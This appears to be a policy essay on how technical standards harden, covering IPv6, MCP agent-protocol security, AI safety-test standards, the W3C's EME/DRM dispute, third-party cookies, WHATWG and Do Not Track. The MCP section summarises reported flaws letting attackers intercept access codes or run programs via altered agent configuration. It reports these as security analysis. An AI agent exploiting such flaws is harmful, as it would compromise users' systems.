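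Other measurements are lower. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services matching IPv4* reports that APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts global use at 43%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) notes that a single global figure hides large differences between countries. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, dismisses Google's number as "us humans looking at youtube" and says IPv6 makes up only about 10% of traffic at a large Seattle exchange where networks pass data to one another.

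DNSSEC and RPKI have more of a collective action problem than HTTPS. If a bank signs its entry in the internet's address book with DNSSEC, its customers are safer only if the computers that look up the entry also check the signature. A network that registers its routes with RPKI depends on other networks to reject false ones. A website that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors straight away. Browser makers also supported HTTPS.

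Bucknall and colleagues chose four cases in which a fix spread slowly, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. They don't compare these cases with protocols that had strong security from the start, some of which may have failed because they were too hard to build or use. But the cases show that a published fix can take twenty years to reach most people, even if nobody disputes that it works.

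### An early test in agent protocols

AI agent protocols are spreading much faster than the internet did. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give agents a single way to connect to outside tools. Developers make their tools available through small programs called MCP servers. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers. The internet took about two decades to connect that many computers.

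MCP has already had trouble with its method for controlling access. In March 2025 it added an optional way for an agent's software to get permission to use a restricted server. This relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the software registers itself with a server it hasn't used before. Server operators had to implement much of this themselves, and many lacked the expertise. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, tested real servers that used authorisation and found a flaw in the registration method on 96.6% of them. Some of these flaws let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access.

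In November 2025 the protocol's maintainers moved to a different method. They kept the old one, an optional feature with a serious security problem, as a fallback because removing it would have cut off software that had come to depend on it in only eight months.

A second case came in April 2026, when the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes certain start-up commands to the operating system without checking them. An attacker who could alter an agent's configuration could run any program on the user's computer. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a flaw in MCP, which assumes that the configuration is trustworthy, and that developers of applications using MCP should add their own safeguards. One proposed fix, to launch only verified servers, would have stopped every existing server started by such commands from launching until its author published new documentation.

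Both cases support the warning about delay, but some evidence goes against it. MCP's maintainers changed the recommended method within months, whereas websites took many years to adopt HTTPS. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control, which they criticise on other grounds, could help a protocol's leaders put security first. They also say they haven't shown that MCP has a lasting security deficit. Many attacks on agents still have no robust fix, so MCP's designers couldn't have built one in at the start.

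### What could harden in AI safety

MCP fits Arthur's model closely, because a tool developer gains by using the same protocol as everyone else. Safety tests fit it less well. If one developer uses a particular test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, another developer can still get useful results from a different test, and either of them can run both. Customers and regulators would find it easier to compare models if everyone used the same test, but a developer whose model compares badly might prefer a different one.

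People could still become attached to a particular test. Auditors certified by SAFA might learn one set of tests and resist another, much as typists did with keyboard layouts. But benchmarks go out of date so quickly that somebody has to replace them anyway. The bigger danger may be that people keep relying on a certificate after the test behind it has gone out of date.

A numerical threshold can last longer once it is in a law. California's legislators kept their computing threshold even after DeepSeek R1 had cast doubt on it. Arthur's model doesn't explain this, since nobody gains from other people using the number. The better explanation is political. Changing a statute takes effort, and companies just below a threshold have a reason to oppose lowering it. SAFA could change a benchmark threshold without a legislative vote, but its founders would then be deciding which models need assessment,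 including their own and their competitors'.

The organisation that writes the tests may be harder to replace than the tests. If auditors hold SAFA's certificates and companies copy its rules into the safety frameworks that California enforces, a rival body would have to win over both groups. Such lock-in isn't inevitable. The IETF's standards prevailed on the internet despite ISO's official standing, and IETF participants took the power to approve standards away from their own board. But the accountants' committee in London reformed only under pressure from the SEC. Bucknall and colleagues note that people who dislike how MCP's leaders run it could copy the protocol and develop their own version, but doubt this would work because many of the companies that might back a rival already support MCP.

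Norms, or shared expectations about behavior, can persist without an official document. MCP's specification puts much of the responsibility for safety on users, who "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Anthropic's answer to OX Security likewise left the safeguards to application developers. If the industry gets used to this division, anyone who later wants to move some responsibility back to the protocol's designers will have to overcome habit as well as technical difficulties.

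A useful norm can harden too. SB 53 turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty for large developers. It also kept a less demanding part of the practice, which lets developers choose their own tests.

This is a reason to settle some questions earlier than others. Legislators or a standards body could decide now that developers must give outside evaluators access to models and report serious incidents, because neither rule depends on knowing which test is best. Companies will probably find both rules harder to accept after years of working without them. The tests and thresholds should be easy to replace, perhaps with an expiry date that forces a review. Making them replaceable would follow Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable, and separating them from the rules is close to Roberts and Ziosi's distinction between processes and detailed specifications.

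It would help much less with a danger that is serious enough to need a limit now but that nobody knows how to test for. If a standards body set a provisional limit, companies would have a strong interest in loosening a cautious one at the first review and just as strong an interest in keeping a lenient one.

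## The fight over copy protection in the browser

On 18 September 2017 the W3C published Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), the standard for playing copy-protected video in a browser, although more than a third of the members who took a side had voted against it. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, W3C chief executive Jeff Jaffe called the dispute "one of the most divisive debates" in the consortium's history. By the end, the main disagreement was legal, so working code couldn't settle it. Opponents wanted the companies behind EME to promise not to sue people who examined it for flaws or built products that worked with it.

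### How EME works

Netflix's contracts with Hollywood required it to protect some films with digital rights management (DRM), software that controls who can play a file and tries to stop them copying it. Websites used to do this through plug-ins such as Adobe Flash and Microsoft Silverlight, which people had to install separately. HTML5, the new version of the web's main language, let browsers play ordinary video without a plug-in. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) so that browsers could play protected video without one too.

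When somebody presses play on a protected video, the web page and the browser work with a content decryption module, which is DRM software on the user's device, and with a licence server that holds the keys to the video (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, *Your DRM Can Watch You Too*, 2023).

1. The page's code names the DRM system it needs. The browser checks for a matching module and starts it.
2. The page opens a session, which is a separate store for keys and is empty at first.
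3. The page gives the module some data that came with the encrypted video and identifies the keys. The module turns this into a licence request.
4. The page sends the request to the licence server. For a paying subscriber, the server sends back a licence containing the keys and the rules for using them, such as when they expire.
5. The page passes the licence to the module, which decrypts the video and sends it on for display. If the rules allow, the module can later request a renewal.

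EME standardises the commands that the page sends to the browser. It doesn't standardise the module or the contents of the messages between the module and the server, which the browser only forwards. The main modules, Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay, are all proprietary.

Every browser that supports EME must support a simple system called Clear Key, which anyone can build from published specifications. But Clear Key doesn't perform any DRM function, and the W3C's *HTML Media Extensions to continue work* acknowledged that it might not satisfy film distributors. The working group had also tried to design a common interface for the modules, but decided this was outside the scope of the first version. EME also doesn't define the sandbox, the restricted environment that isolates a module from the rest of the computer, although Firefox and Chrome both use one.

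Anyone can write the EME part of a browser, but the browser still can't play Netflix without a module from Google, Microsoft or Apple.

### The law against breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting round a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A first offence can bring a fine of up to $500,000 and five years in prison, according to GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023), and companies can also sue. The prohibition can apply even when the purpose is otherwise lawful, such as adapting a film for colour-blind viewers. Many other countries have similar laws, partly because the United States has asked for them in trade agreements.

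The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that defends researchers in such cases, worried most about security research. Lawyers for copyright holders had argued, sometimes successfully, that the law also forbids publishing information that would help others break a lock, which a description of a security flaw can do. EFF collected statements that researchers had made to the US Copyright Office. One came from Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with diabetes, who had avoided studying insulin pumps on a lawyer's advice. He injected insulin by hand because nobody independent had checked the pumps' code.

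Researchers could normally test any W3C standard and publish what they found. EFF feared that EME would make it legally risky to do this with software in browsers that billions of people use. Some W3C members doubted that section 1201 covered EME. The Library of Congress had recently granted an exemption for some security research, but it reconsiders these exemptions every three years, and they don't apply outside the United States.

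### A compromise modelled on patents

EFF at first tried to stop the project. When the W3C published the first draft in May 2013, more than 20,000 people and groups had already protested. Jaffe defended the draft in the W3C's *Perspectives on Encrypted Media Extension Reaching First Public Working Draft*, arguing that owners of expensive films would otherwise keep them off the open web. EFF, which had been taking part as an invited expert, became a full member, and its first act was to file a formal objection, according to The Register's *EFF files objections with W3C decrying addition of DRM to HTML5* (2013). EFF thought the studios would not carry out their threat to withhold films, citing music and digital television as evidence that "commercial content goes where the users are".

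That September Tim Berners-Lee, then the W3C's Director, ruled that protected video was within the working group's scope. EFF warned that other industries would ask for similar controls. Font companies had demanded something like DRM for web fonts about five years earlier but didn't get it. Photographers and publishers who wanted to restrict the copying of pictures and text could now cite EME as a precedent.

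Having lost that argument, EFF offered to drop its opposition if everyone in the working group signed a covenant, a binding promise not to use section 1201 or similar laws to sue anyone for:

- circumventing an implementation of the standard;
- publishing an implementation that doesn't comply with the standard;
- disclosing a flaw in the standard or in any implementation of it.

Companies could still sue for copyright infringement, theft of trade secrets or breach of contract. EFF surveyed US circumvention cases and concluded that all of them could have gone ahead even if the plaintiff had signed.

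EFF copied the idea from the W3C's patent policy. The W3C had faced a similar argument over software patents around 1999, and it later required companies in a working group not to use their patents against people who implemented the group's standards. With this policy, the W3C didn't have to decide whether software patents were good or bad, and EFF wanted it to treat DRM the same way.

This precedent shows that the W3C could attach a legal promise to technical work. But a company that signs the patent promise also benefits, because its competitors can't use their patents against it either. The DRM covenant would mainly have protected researchers, disabled viewers and start-ups outside the working group, so it was more like a safety standard.

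### Who rejected the covenant

The working group's charter was due for renewal in early 2016, and the W3C polled its members in December 2015. EFF reported that more than three quarters of those who commented on the covenant supported it. Several members, including Stanford University, the Open University and the payments company Ripple, said they would oppose the renewal without the covenant.

The W3C set up a task force, which discussed the covenant for several months. In a reply to EFF's public criticism, the W3C said that "the large majority" of members did not want to accept either the covenant as written or a slightly different version from another member. In April 2016 the W3C extended the charter until the end of September without a covenant.

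Both accounts could be true if most members had ignored the covenant in December and rejected it when the W3C asked them directly. But the W3C also said that the text members voted on differed from the one EFF had published, while EFF later insisted that nobody had ever put the question to the members. Outsiders couldn't check, because the members' discussions were confidential. The W3C argued that confidentiality lets members speak frankly, but it also let companies reject the covenant without publicly explaining why.

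EFF next suggested letting the work continue but making a covenant a condition of finishing it. The novelist Cory Doctorow, EFF's representative at the W3C, thought the Director had passed over this option in April because the working group hadn't discussed it yet, and he tried to start that discussion. The group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, replied that the covenant was outside the group's charter. The W3C agreed, and the charter's wording seems to support them.

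When members can't agree, the W3C's default is generally to let a working group continue under its existing charter. Work on EME was already chartered, so it could continue without consensus, but adding the covenant required consensus. The most important decision was therefore the one in 2013 to put protected video within the group's scope, two years before the dispute over the covenant peaked.

### The decision of 6 July 2017

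In March 2017 the W3C asked its members to review the finished text, and about 23 objected. On 28 June Joseph Lorenzo Hall, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, proposed a much narrower covenant that would protect only people who looked for privacy and security flaws. He expected it to leave both sides a little unhappy.

Doctorow (2017) replied the same day that this was only the second meaningful compromise anyone had offered, but EFF couldn't support it because it would still let companies sue people who adapted video for disabled viewers or built competing players. The refusal was consistent with EFF's position, but it meant the researchers' main defender had turned down a proposal to protect them. Netflix and Google might have rejected Hall's version too, though it would have required much less of them than EFF's.

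Eight days later Berners-Lee approved EME. The W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* grouped the objections under seven headings.

| Objection | The Director's answer |
|---|---|
| EME doesn't protect users well enough | The requirements were already there, but the editor should gather them in one place |
| Free software projects will struggle to support it | Already addressed: EME itself can be open source, and nobody has to implement it |
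| It doesn't define the decryption modules | Overruled for the first version, but open for later ones |
| It has no covenant | Overruled |
| It makes video harder to adapt for disabled people | EME is better than the alternatives, and the text now makes this clearer |
| It makes life harder for new browsers | Already addressed: some new browsers had obtained a module |
| Archives won't be able to preserve films | A good point about copyright law, but outside the W3C's scope |

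Berners-Lee supported the idea of protecting researchers but didn't think a request from "a minority of Members" should block work the group was chartered to do. The decision recommended that companies not use the DMCA against security and privacy researchers and invited them to adopt guidelines, but neither was binding.

EFF then filed the first appeal in the W3C's history. EFF wanted the W3C to ask members whether it should negotiate a covenant before publishing EME. The W3C instead asked them whether they supported the Director's decision, so a member that wanted both EME and a covenant could not vote for that. Most of the campaign took place in private, and Techdirt complained in *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) that the vote itself was secret. In August, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a blockchain network and employs security researchers, made its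 objection public in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* (Pitts, 2017).

The vote ended in mid-September. W3C (2017) reported that 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. InfoQ (2017) put the share in favour at 58.4%, which includes abstentions in the total. Without them, the share was 65.5%.

Most members didn't vote. The W3C described its membership only as "more than 400", so turnout was at most 46%, and the 108 supporters were at most 27% of members. Many of those who didn't vote may have had no stake in online video.

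A clear majority of the members who voted supported the decision, but it did not meet the W3C's own definition of consensus, which requires that nobody sustain an objection. EFF resigned on the day the standard came out. In its resignation letter, it accused the W3C of letting one side of the debate impose its will on the other. It also claimed that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea and wished their employers were on the other side. Jaffe thought the process had worked well, since everyone had been heard and the Director had answered each objection in detail.

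### Could the W3C have refused?

Berners-Lee made the case for EME in *On EME in HTML5*, a February 2017 post on the W3C's blog. He argued that the W3C couldn't forbid DRM because it is not a court or a legislature, and that browser makers would build EME even if the W3C refused to recommend it. Without EME, he said, streaming companies could write their own code for web pages or move their customers to apps, set-top boxes and games consoles.

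Berners-Lee also thought viewers were safer watching in a browser than in an app. A phone app can report to the film company exactly which scenes someone watches, and may get them to share their calendar. An app on an ordinary computer might install spyware. With EME, the company learns that a viewer has unlocked a film, but the browser can keep the decryption module in a sandbox and stop it from reporting anything more.

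Berners-Lee wrote that section 1201 put "innocent security researchers at risk of dire punishment". But EME gave the W3C too little leverage to extract a covenant, and the companies in the working group weren't the ones most likely to sue.

EFF replied that the W3C had leverage. It was giving EME its staff, patent commitments and reputation, and could have asked for a covenant in return. EFF also argued that the advantages Berners-Lee described depended on a covenant, because a sandbox protects people only if it works, and companies could threaten the researchers who tested it. EFF said that DRM makers, several of which belonged to the W3C, can often sue more easily than film studios because they can show at once that somebody broke their lock. The covenant wouldn't bind everyone, but neither did the W3C's patent policy, since companies that never join can still buy up patents in order to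 sue.

By 2017 Berners-Lee was almost certainly right that a refusal by the W3C wouldn't have stopped EME. Chrome, Internet Explorer, Safari, Firefox and Edge had all adopted it by 2016, according to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard*. EME's main editors worked or had worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix. These companies controlled popular browsers and one of the services people most wanted to watch, and they could connect them without the W3C's permission.

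The argument is weaker for 2013, when EME was an early draft. Google, Microsoft and Netflix could have finished it privately, but they brought it to the W3C and put up with more than four years of argument, so they must have wanted something from the W3C. The W3C's involvement also helped EME spread beyond browsers. IPTV Forum Japan, which writes standards for internet television, included EME in a standard available since December 2014 and said it had adopted EME "as the open standard". That was almost three years before the W3C's final approval, which suggests that the W3C's most valuable contribution was hosting the work. The W3C had already made much of that contribution by the time of the dispute over the covenant.

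Berners-Lee's argument is also stronger against a ban on DRM than against EFF's request for a covenant. A company that had no intention of suing researchers would have given up little by signing it. The companies might still have refused and left, perhaps because they didn't want to set a precedent. The W3C would then have lost its influence over the text, which would have been a real loss. Jaffe credited critics with improving EME's security, privacy and accessibility. Under the final version, decryption modules are not supposed to make their own network connections, and users must have a way to clear stored data. A private agreement between three companies might have included neither protection.

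The W3C probably couldn't have kept DRM out of browsers, but it might have won some protection for researchers by making that protection a condition of starting the work. SAFA's founders haven't settled its terms of membership yet, so this would be the time for outsiders to ask that members promise not to sue people who probe their models for dangerous flaws.

### Did browsers protect privacy?

Patat and colleagues later tested how well browsers followed EME's privacy guidelines. They studied Widevine, the most widely used module, on six desktop browsers and nine Android ones. When Widevine requests a licence, it sends an identifier containing details of the device. The EME guidelines recommend encrypting such identifiers because a website could otherwise use them to track people.

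All five desktop browsers that supported EME sent the identifier unencrypted at least some of the time. On Linux they never encrypted it. On Windows and macOS they encrypted it in the first request but not when renewing a licence. On Android, Chrome, Edge, Opera and Samsung's browser encrypted it every time, while Firefox and two browsers that advertise their privacy, Firefox Focus and Ghostery, never did.

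The leak matters more on phones. Desktop computers with the same version of Widevine share a certificate, so it can't single out one person. On Android, each of the 317 real phones and roughly 18,000 simulated ones had a different certificate. A phone's certificate stayed the same after the researchers deleted it and made the phone request a new one, including in a two-year test on one device. A website could use it to recognise a phone even after its owner had cleared all cookies. Firefox asks users before it lets a site use DRM, whereas Chrome allows it by default.

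Browsers did better on stored licences. Most blocked and deleted them along with cookies, as EME recommends, but Opera and Samsung's browser on Android kept them after users cleared their data.

Patat and colleagues concluded that the guidelines were too vague and didn't bind anyone. They didn't run the same tests on apps or old plug-ins, so Berners-Lee may still be right that EME is safer than those. But the W3C had presented better privacy as a reason to approve EME, and it couldn't force browser makers to provide it. The researchers found the problems by reverse-engineering Widevine, the sort of work EFF had wanted to protect. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, acknowledged their findings in its hall of fame.

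### Legal threats to researchers

Others who studied Widevine broke its encryption. Widevine's weakest level of protection, L3, runs entirely in software and protects only low-quality video. In January 2019 David Buchanan announced a flaw in L3 but published no exploit code before Google fixed it. In October 2020 Tomer Hadad released a working browser extension. KrebsOnSecurity's *Google Mending Another Crack in Widevine* (2020) quotes Hadad as saying the extension was meant to show that hiding how software works can't protect it for ever. Google said it was updating L3 to deal with the problem.

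The next month Google sent the code-sharing site GitHub a takedown notice under section 1201 against widevine-l3-decryptor, a project based on the new break. In *A Modest Proposal In The New Age of DMCA Takedown Aggression*, Kühn (2020) expressed shock that a company with a relatively good record on such matters had done this. Google also claimed copyright in some of the files, which would have been a separate, more ordinary reason for the notice.

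EFF had predicted that companies would make section 1201 claims over EME, and this one came from Google, which had helped write the standard. It's a mixed case, though, because the code that demonstrated the flaw could also help people copy films. EFF's covenant might not have prevented the takedown notice, because it only barred lawsuits. But it would have made the notice less frightening, since Google couldn't have followed it with a section 1201 suit.

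Later notices targeted tools that look much more like piracy tools. TorrentFreak (2022) reported that the film studios' trade association asked GitHub to remove scripts with names such as "Netflix-4K-Script". In April 2025 the owner of OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult videos, sent a similar notice, according to TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub*. EFF's covenant was not meant to protect people who copy films illegally.

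None of these cases was a lawsuit against someone for reporting a flaw in an EME module. This is some, though not very strong, evidence that EFF overestimated the danger. Radcliffe's decision to leave insulin pumps alone became public only because the Copyright Office held hearings, and a researcher who avoids Widevine for the same reason may never mention it.

### Small browsers and the missing module

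The harm to small browser makers is easier to see. Samuel Maddock spent two years building Metastream, an open-source browser that let people in different places watch the same video together. It needed Google's Widevine to play Netflix or Hulu. Maddock recounts in *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me* that Google rejected the application after four months because it wouldn't support DRM in an open-source project of this kind. Maddock could either give up on the desktop browser or turn Metastream into an extension for Google's own browser, Chrome.

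Maddock's *The End of Indie Web Browsers* lists three other projects that got no response from Google. Brave, a larger company, also had to wait, and its co-founder Brian Bondy complained that "small share browsers are at the mercy of Google". Microsoft's PlayReady had a clearer application process but cost $10,000 upfront, plus 35 cents per copy of the browser sold. Apple didn't appear to license FairPlay to other browser makers.

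This is one frustrated developer's account, and the list is short. The W3C was also right that some newcomers had obtained a module, since Brave and Vivaldi both got Widevine. But plug-ins were easier for new browsers in one respect, because a developer could support the general plug-in interface and leave users to install Flash or Silverlight themselves. With EME, the developer needs a licence from a company that probably makes a competing browser.

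The covenant would have helped Maddock only a little. It would have stopped Google from using section 1201 to sue someone who built a compatible module without permission. But it wouldn't have required Google to license Widevine, and Netflix would still have had no reason to send its keys to a module the studios didn't trust.

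## What browser makers could ignore or overrule

The W3C could publish privacy guidelines for EME but couldn't make browser makers follow them. The IETF had the same problem twenty years earlier, in February 1997, when it told browser makers to block third-party cookies unless the user had chosen to allow them. The two main browsers, made by Netscape and Microsoft, kept accepting them.

### The cookie rule of 1997

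A web server normally can't tell whether two requests come from the same browser. This makes it hard to run an online shop, because the server can't keep track of what a customer has put in the basket. Netscape's first browser, released in September 1994, addressed this with cookies. A cookie is a short piece of text that the server sends to the browser, and the browser returns it with each later request to that server.

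Cookies also let companies follow people between websites. Suppose a news site carries an advert stored on an advertising network's server. When the browser fetches the advert, the network sends a cookie with it. This is a third-party cookie, because the reader never chose to visit the network. When the reader later opens a health site that uses the same network, the browser returns the cookie, usually with the address of the page. The network can then list what that person read on every site it supplies with adverts, even if it doesn't know their name.

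In December 1995 a small IETF group led by David Kristol, of Bell Labs, began writing a cookie standard. Kristol had proposed a simpler design, but the group started from Netscape's because it was already in use. Two months later one member, Koen Holtman, persuaded the others that companies could use third-party cookies to build profiles of people. Hardly anyone was doing so yet. The advertising network DoubleClick had incorporated only that January, and the group first discussed it in June. The engineers foresaw the harm early and wrote a rule against it, so Collingridge's dilemma didn't arise here.

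The standard, RFC 2109, prohibited browsers from accepting or sending third-party cookies by default, though they could let users opt in. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, had pushed for stricter privacy wording than the working group thought practical.

The advertising networks hadn't known that the IETF was working on the standard, and they protested when it came out. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued that 99% of people would see no reason to change the default, so the rule was basically a ban. He was probably right about defaults. A 2001 study found that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views. The rule's supporters replied that the networks could still deliver adverts and would only lose the ability to target them using people's browsing history. The working group kept the rule in RFC 2965, which replaced the first standard in October 2000.

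Netscape and Microsoft ignored both versions. In 2001, their latest browsers still accepted third-party cookies by default (Shah and Kesan, 2001, *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*). Kristol's explanation was that the two companies gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses that ran websites. Those businesses wanted advertising, and the networks that supplied it wanted to target it. People who used a free browser had much less influence. Kristol was on the losing side, but his explanation fits Netscape's decision to add a control for refusing third-party cookies and leave it off by default.

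RFC 2109 also had a technical flaw. It attached new labels to cookies, and Internet Explorer treated the last unfamiliar label as the cookie itself, while Netscape's browser used the first. The group had to invent a second set of headers (the lines of information that accompany a web request or reply). Websites and browser makers each had little to gain from adopting these headers until the other did. This probably explains why the new format failed, but it doesn't explain the third-party default, because a browser could refuse old-style third-party cookies without any help from websites.

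By August 1997 participants were repeating the same arguments. Kristol took the privacy rules out of the draft so that the group could settle the technical text, then put them back in February 1998. To Kristol's surprise, nobody commented. An IETF chair could reasonably treat that silence as agreement. But a critic who worked for a major vendor had already more or less told Kristol that the company would never support the standard, so it may have stopped objecting because it planned to ignore the document.

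### The standard comes to match the browsers

The IETF gave up its rule on third-party cookies in 2011. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) observed that no earlier specification described how cookies actually worked on the internet. The new standard documented existing practice and deliberately added nothing to it. It called third-party cookies "particularly worrisome" but left browser makers free to experiment with policies for them and endorsed none.

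This document was much more useful to programmers, who could now build a browser that worked with real websites. It was also an admission that the IETF couldn't set the default. Another of Barth's reasons for caution was that blocking often fails to protect people from websites determined to get round it. For example, two cooperating sites can track someone without cookies by putting identifying information in their links.

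Some browser makers later adopted the 1997 default for their own reasons. Mozilla began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in Firefox in 2019, and in March 2020 Apple made Safari block all third-party cookies. Apple makes most of its money from devices, so blocking cost it little. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, announced in January 2020 that Chrome would phase out third-party cookies within two years, then repeatedly postponed the change.

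Google wanted to replace third-party cookies with the Privacy Sandbox, tools that would let the browser help choose and measure adverts without revealing each person's browsing to outside companies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worried that Google would cut off its advertising rivals from tracking data while keeping its own. In February 2022 Google agreed to let the CMA oversee the design. CMA (2025) reports that Google decided in July 2024 not to remove third-party cookies but to ask Chrome's users whether they wanted them, and that it dropped that plan too in April 2025.

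In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) gave Google's reasons, including "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers. Chrome users can still block third-party cookies in settings, and private browsing mode blocks them by default. In October 2025 Google said it would retire most of the replacement tools, which few companies had adopted, and the CMA released Google from its commitments. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation had opposed the release.

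The W3C had no more influence over Google than the IETF did. Pixel Envy's *Third-Party Cookies Have Got to Go* covers Google's decision in 2024 to abandon its plan to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome. It quotes Hadley Beeman of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, who said that "third-party cookies are not good for the web", but Chrome continued to accept them.

The delay since 1997 had made the change harder in a way Kristol's group could hardly have foreseen. If Netscape and Microsoft had followed the rule at once, they would have annoyed a few young advertising companies. By 2020 a large industry relied on third-party cookies, and Google, which made the most popular browser, was also the biggest company in that industry. Even a change that protected users could look like an abuse of market power, so the CMA had good reason to investigate.

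The IETF is now revising the standard again. *Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), a July draft whose editors work for Apple and Google, recommends that browsers restrict third-party cookies as much "as compatibility constraints permit". It doesn't require any particular method, and states that it is too early to declare a consensus on one. Google could presumably follow the recommendation and still accept third-party cookies in Chrome if it judged that blocking them would break too many websites.

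### How the W3C lost HTML

The W3C lost control of HTML, its best-known standard. After finishing HTML 4.01 in 1999, it turned to XHTML, a version that followed the strict rules of XML, a general format for structured data. Browsers had always guessed what badly written pages were meant to say, but under XML's rules a single unclosed tag made them stop and show an error. Strict pages would have been easier for other software to read, but most existing pages contained mistakes, and people tend to blame the browser when a page won't open. The W3C's next version, XHTML 2, was not fully compatible with older pages.

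At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, but the participants voted against it. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera had set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to do the work themselves. ZDNet's Catalin Cimpanu, quoted in Michael Tsai's blog post *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019), attributes the split to both the W3C's slow pace and its plans for XHTML.

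The rebels had little power in the browser market. Internet Explorer had more than 90% of it in 2004, and Microsoft didn't join them. But they had a plan that browser makers could carry out gradually. The rebels wrote down how browsers should treat existing pages, including those with mistakes, and added features that website owners wanted. Owners could ignore the new features until enough visitors had a suitable browser. XHTML 2 required much more of website owners, and no major browser maker was building it.

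According to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of* (2019), the W3C announced in October 2006 that it would work with WHATWG on HTML, and in 2009 it closed the XHTML 2 group. The two organizations produced HTML5 together but divided the editing again in 2012. The W3C wanted finished, numbered versions, which suited its review process and patent commitments. WHATWG preferred a "living standard" that its editors could change at any time, because browser makers update their products constantly.

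For several years HTML had two official descriptions, and browser makers mostly used WHATWG's. The final break came in April 2018 over the DOM, the standard that lets a page's code read and change what is on the page. The W3C planned to approve its own version 4.1, but Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, by then all WHATWG members, opposed it. The document did not advance, even though the W3C had hundreds of other members, according to ZDNet's *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*.

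In May 2019 the W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement under which WHATWG would maintain the HTML and DOM standards, W3C participants would contribute to them there, and the W3C would put occasional snapshots through its own approval process. The W3C said in its announcement that having two competing specifications was "generally harmful". In 2021 the two bodies extended these terms to further specifications. The W3C now says on its website that WHATWG's text is the current HTML standard and makes all earlier ones obsolete.

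### Who has the final say

Anyone can suggest a change to HTML through WHATWG, and an editor decides whether to make it. Under WHATWG's working rules, a new feature normally needs support from at least two makers of browser engines (the parts of browsers that turn code into visible pages) and no strong objection from another. Disputes that the editors can't settle go to a Steering Group with one representative each from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. A university or a disability charity can argue for a change, but it has no seat on the Steering Group. The W3C can refuse to endorse a snapshot of the standard, which would be embarrassing but wouldn't change any browser.

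Even these four companies aren't equals. The approximate shares of web use below show how much the market has changed. StatCounter estimated the 2025 figures from visits to websites that use its software.

| Date | Leading browsers |
|---|---|
| Early 1997 | Internet Explorer 20–30% and growing, with Netscape Navigator ahead of it |
| Mid-2004 | Internet Explorer over 90% |
| Mid-2025 | Chrome about 68%, Safari 16%, Edge 5%, Firefox 2–3% |

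The shares are even more lopsided by engine than by browser. Microsoft rebuilt Edge on Google's engine, Blink, in January 2020, and Opera and Samsung's browser also use it. So in mid-2025 Blink had roughly three quarters of web use, Apple's WebKit had most of the rest, and Mozilla's Gecko had 2–3%. The Blink figure is slightly too high because Chrome on iPhones generally runs on Apple's engine. Mozilla has the same formal standing as Google in the Steering Group, but website owners have little use for a feature that only Firefox supports.

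Leaving HTML to the browser makers has mostly worked well. The standard describes what browsers do, so a developer who follows it can expect a page to work. Each browser maker also has a strong reason to cooperate, because people will stop using a browser that can't open their bank's website. That pressure didn't push browser makers to follow the cookie rule, because a page with third-party cookies opens normally and the person being tracked doesn't notice anything wrong.

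### Why Do Not Track failed

Do Not Track failed even though browser makers followed the standard. When a user chooses a setting, the browser adds a short header to each request, with a value of 1 if the user prefers not to be tracked and 0 if tracking is acceptable. If the user hasn't chosen, the browser doesn't send the header. A website can also ask a visitor for an exception, which the browser remembers.

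Websites and advertising networks that receive the Do Not Track signal decide how to respond to it, because the signal, unlike a cookie block, doesn't itself prevent anything. Microsoft and Apple added the setting to their browsers in the spring of 2011. In September 2011 the W3C set up a Tracking Protection Working Group to agree on what the signal should mean. Google added the setting to Chrome in November 2012.

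The group brought together browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) lists editors from Google and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The document on the signal itself had editors from Adobe and Apple. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the online advertising industry, also took part. This was a better mix than the IETF had for cookies, when advertising networks learned of the standard only after its publication. But it also meant that people who wanted tracking to stop had to reach agreement with people who made a living from it.

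Privacy advocates and advertisers disagreed most about what a website should stop doing when a user turned on the setting. Privacy advocates wanted the site to stop collecting data about people's movements between sites. Advertisers were more willing to stop using the data to choose adverts, but wanted to keep collecting it for other purposes, such as measuring whether adverts worked. A user could reasonably have expected either.

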